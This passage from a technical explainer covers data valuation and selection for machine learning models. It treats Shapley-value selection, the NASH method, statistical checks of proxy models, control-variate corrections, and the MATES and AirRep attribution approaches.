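$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)$$

where $f$ never decreases. Replacing an example with one of higher weight then never lowers the utility, so the examples with the highest Shapley values form the best subset of every size. A simple kernel classifier, in which each training example casts a vote of fixed strength, satisfies this condition for a single validation example. FreeShap's kernel regression doesn't fit the pattern, because the coefficients change when an example joins the subset.

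In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues compared subsets selected by Shapley value with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the selected subsets were slightly better or worse than the average random subset and much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, the selected subsets matched or beat the best random subset.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to predict whether selection will work. They fit the formula above to utilities already computed for the Shapley values, then measure the fitting error on other subsets. Selection usually worked well when the error was low, but results varied widely when it was high. Applying this test to a proxy's utilities shows whether adding up values suits the proxy, but not whether the proxy resembles the target.

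*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a remedy called NASH. It computes a separate Shapley value for each training example's effect on each validation example. This needs no extra training, because accuracy is just the average of the separate results. If $\phi_i(v)$ is example $i$'s value for validation example $v$, NASH builds the chosen set $M$ one example at a time, each time picking the example that most increases

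$$-\sum_v \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v)\Big)$$

The exponential reduces the credit for helping with a validation example the more the chosen data already cover it. Suppose A has values of 0.6 and 0 for two validation examples, B has 0.5 and 0, and C has 0 and 0.4. Their average values are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, so ordinary selection picks A and B. With $\lambda = 3$, NASH also picks A first, but then picks C because adding it gives a score of −0.47, higher than the −1.04 from adding B.

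NASH generally selected better data than both ordinary Shapley selection and random choice. The experiments included BERT and Llama 2, with values from FreeShap. NASH improved on ordinary Shapley selection by combining values from the same kernel proxy differently, so the proxy did not cause all of the weakness of ordinary selection. The paper uses KNN-Shapley only to choose data for nearest-neighbour classifiers, so it doesn't test those values as a proxy for a neural network.

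### Is the proxy at fault, or the sum of values?

A developer can separate the two problems by comparing the sum of the proxy's values, the proxy's utility, and the target's utility on the same random subsets.

| Comparison | What a low correlation suggests |
|---|---|
| Sum of proxy values and proxy's utility | Joint effects that a sum can't capture, or sampling error in the values |
| Proxy's utility and target's utility | Proxy error or retraining noise |
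| Sum of proxy values and target's utility | Any of these |

The first comparison doesn't require training the target model. If it fails, a more accurate proxy may not help, and a method such as NASH is worth trying first.

### A check with a few retrainings

The other two comparisons require retraining the target on some subsets:

1. Draw random subsets that played no part in computing the values, of about the size that matters for the intended use.
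2. Train the target twice on each subset, with different random seeds.
3. Compute the proxy's prediction for each subset and correlate it with the target's average result.
4. Estimate the retraining noise from the difference between the two runs and correct the correlation for it.
5. Plot the predictions against the results, because a correlation doesn't reveal errors in size.

Training twice on each of many subsets is usually better than training many times on each of a few. Vary and colleagues derive error bounds for a fixed total number of runs $N$. If the evaluator only averages repeated runs, the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the noise correction, the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

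For a rank correlation, a second correction removes the bias from using few subsets. If $\hat\rho$ is the Spearman correlation and $\hat\tau$ the Kendall correlation over $M$ subsets, the unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}$$

With 20 subsets, $\hat\rho = 0.40$ and $\hat\tau = 0.28$, this gives 0.42.

Random variation from the choice of subsets is a bigger problem. For a Pearson correlation $r$ between roughly normal quantities, the standard 95% confidence interval is

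$$\tanh\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{M-3}}\Big)$$

| Measured correlation | 95% interval, 20 subsets | 95% interval, 100 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.72 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Intervals for rank correlations are somewhat wider. Twenty subsets are therefore enough to identify a useless proxy, but not to distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

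These intervals describe the correlation with noisy results. If the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.39, as in the earlier WikiText-2 experiments, and each subset has one run, dividing by the noise factor raises a correlation from 0.60 to 0.71. The interval for 20 subsets becomes 0.25 to 0.97, and it would be wider if the ratio were also estimated from only 20 subsets. When the noise is very large, the estimated signal can be negative, and Vary and colleagues' algorithm then returns a correlation of zero.

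The table applies to a single output, such as overall accuracy. An LDS averaged over many test examples has a narrower interval, but the test examples are not independent, because each training run affects all of them. A bootstrap, which recalculates the score on resampled data, should therefore resample whole subsets. Two proxies are best compared on the same subsets, so that the same noise affects both scores.

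Random subsets are a poor test of a proxy used for data selection. They all contain a similar mixture of examples, while a set of top-ranked examples may be full of near-duplicates. A developer who plans to train on a selected set should also test the proxy by training the target model on that set, or on a smaller one chosen in the same way.

### Correcting the values with paired runs

The same retrainings can also correct the proxy's values. By linearity, the target's value is the proxy's value minus the Shapley value of the utility error $E$:

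$$\phi_i(U) = \phi_i(\hat U) - \phi_i(E)$$

The first term on the right needs only the proxy, so it can use many subsets. The second needs paired runs, in which the proxy and the target train on the same subsets. For each of $m$ random orders, let $\Delta$ be the utility that example $i$ adds on the target when it joins, and $\hat\Delta$ the utility it adds on the proxy. The corrected value is

$$\phi_i(\hat U) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big(\Delta_t - \hat\Delta_t\big)$$

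In the earlier example with two contributors, the proxy returned 0.66 instead of 0.70 for contributor 1 alone, which lowered that contributor's value from 0.16 to 0.14. When contributor 1 goes first, it adds 0.20 on the target and 0.16 on the proxy, a difference of 0.04. When contributor 2 goes first, contributor 1 adds 0.12 on both, so there is no difference. The average difference over the two orders is 0.02, and adding it to the proxy's 0.14 gives the corrected value, 0.16.

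If the proxy's own value is exact, the corrected value is unbiased however bad the proxy is. But it isn't always more precise than using the target alone. Let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ across orders, and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance is $\sigma^2/m$ for the target alone and

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma\hat\sigma}{m}$$

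with the correction. The correction therefore lowers the variance only if $\rho > \hat\sigma/(2\sigma)$, which is 0.5 when the standard deviations are equal.

Scaling the proxy avoids most of this risk. By linearity, $\phi_i(U) = c\,\phi_i(\hat U) + \phi_i(U - c\,\hat U)$ also holds for any number $c$. The best choice is $c = \rho\sigma/\hat\sigma$, which reduces the variance to $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/m$. Statisticians call this a control variate. The table gives the standard error of a value for $\sigma = \hat\sigma = 0.04$ and 100 orders. Without the proxy, the standard error is 0.0040.

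| Correlation $\rho$ | Simple correction | Scaled correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 0.80 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 0.50 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |
| 0.20 | 0.0051 | 0.0039 |

The developer has to estimate $c$, ideally from separate runs, because reusing the same runs can introduce a small bias. The proxy's value must also be precise, or its sampling error adds to the total error. Nearest-neighbour values meet this condition best because they are exact.

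The correlation that matters here is between marginal contributions, which can be much lower than the correlation between utilities. Retraining noise also limits it. If the target's true marginal contributions have a standard deviation of $s$ across subsets and each run has noise with standard deviation $\nu$, then $\rho$ can be at most

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu^2}}$$

For a single image with $s = 0.002$ and $\nu = 0.003$, the limit is 0.43, so even a perfect proxy would reduce the variance by only 18%. For a hospital with $s = 0.03$, the limit is 0.99, and the variance could fall by 98%. Paired runs are therefore most useful for paying a few large contributors, where the sizes of the values matter most and retraining is still feasible. They don't solve the selection problem, which comes from using Shapley values and remains after the values are corrected.

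### MATES: learning from single training steps

Another approach is to measure some of the target's responses and train a proxy to predict the rest. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) do this while pretraining a language model. They pause every 10,000 steps and take a sample of texts. For each text, they train the current model on it for one step and record how much its loss falls on the LAMBADA last-word test. They fine-tune BERT to predict this change from the text alone. BERT scores the whole pool, and the language model trains until the next pause on a fifth of it, sampled with a preference for high scores.

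The repeated measurements matter because different data are useful at different points in training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, effects measured at 10,000 and 40,000 steps had a correlation of only 0.32. When Yu and colleagues kept updating BERT, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the effects measured at 40,000 steps. Without updates, the correlation stayed below 0.5.

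They pretrained models of two sizes on 25 billion tokens of web text. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks and total compute, including selection, in units of $10^{19}$ operations. DsDm takes its values from a fixed proxy.

| Selection method | Accuracy, 410 million parameters | Compute | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 6.35 | 46.4% | 17.67 |
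| DsDm | 44.9% | 10.72 | 46.7% | 22.04 |
| QuRating (quality ratings based on GPT-3.5) | 45.2% | 26.35 | 46.9% | 37.67 |
| SemDeDup (removing texts with similar meanings) | 45.2% | 7.81 | 47.1% | 19.13 |
| MATES | 45.8% | 8.11 | 47.5% | 19.97 |

The larger model beat random selection on all nine tasks and matched its average accuracy with 43% of the compute. However, the gains are small. If the tasks are independent, the limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a gain of 1.1 points is less than two standard errors of the difference. At that size, the advantage over removing similar texts is 0.4 points.

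The correlation of 0.7 also refers to the effect of one training step, which may differ from the effect of retraining without the text. Yu and colleagues add up the effects of single texts and acknowledge that this ignores interactions between them. In a short test on the smaller model, changing the reference task from LAMBADA to FLAN, a collection of language tasks with written instructions, raised accuracy on easy science questions from 42.2% to 45.1% but lowered it on yes-or-no questions from 59.1% to 56.2%.

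### AirRep: learning from fine-tuned subsets

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) train an embedding model, AirRep, on the results of complete fine-tuning runs. AirRep starts from GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million parameters. To produce its training data, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the loss on held-out examples. AirRep learns to predict which of two subsets gives the lower loss on a given example. Training ignores pairs with nearly equal results, because their order could be due to noise.

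AirRep doesn't simply add up similarities. If $s_i$ is the similarity between training example $i$ and the test example, the score of a subset is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

This gives the most weight to the examples with the strongest positive or negative effects. It can also capture redundancy. For example, a subset with similarities of 0.5 and −1 scores −0.43. Adding an example with a similarity of 2 raises the score by 1.53, but then adding an exact copy of that example raises it by only 0.35.

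Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on data it was not trained on. The table compares the LDS of AirRep, the original embedding model, and LoGra, an influence-function method that uses compressed gradients. Alpaca and Tulu are collections of instructions with answers, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
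| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Once trained, AirRep was also about 80 times faster than LoGra. Most of its advantage in accuracy depends on the weighting. AirRep's mean LDS was 0.26 with the weighting and 0.20 with a plain average, compared with 0.18 for LoGra. Adding the same weighting to LoGra or to the untrained embeddings helped only slightly.

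The version trained on the half-billion-parameter model also predicted the results of larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion parameters) about as well as the best gradient methods. When Sun and colleagues used it to choose 1,000 training examples for each of 66 FLAN tasks, the fine-tuned models did about as well as models trained on examples chosen with gradients or on all the data. Choosing examples with gradients took longer than training on all the data.

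Producing the training data takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once. Sun and colleagues estimate that AirRep starts to save compute over LoGra after about 475,000 examples, when both have used 5.6 GPU hours. That estimate is for a smaller version of AirRep, which was trained on about 100,000 examples instead of 10 million and only matches a LoGra version with 1,152 numbers per example. The version in the table would have to process many more examples before it saved compute.

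AirRep's accuracy also depends on what its training runs covered. When the task was to find training answers with the same safety label as a test answer, the original GTE-Small was right 90.6% of the time and AirRep 87.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep couldn't learn to tell the labels apart because its training conversations contained no harmful content. They tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, not on pretraining.

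AirRep is also unsuitable for payments. Its training rescales the losses for each test example and rewards only ranking subsets correctly, so the scores don't measure how much the loss would change. A training example's weight also depends on the rest of the subset, so the example has no fixed value to convert into a share of the money.
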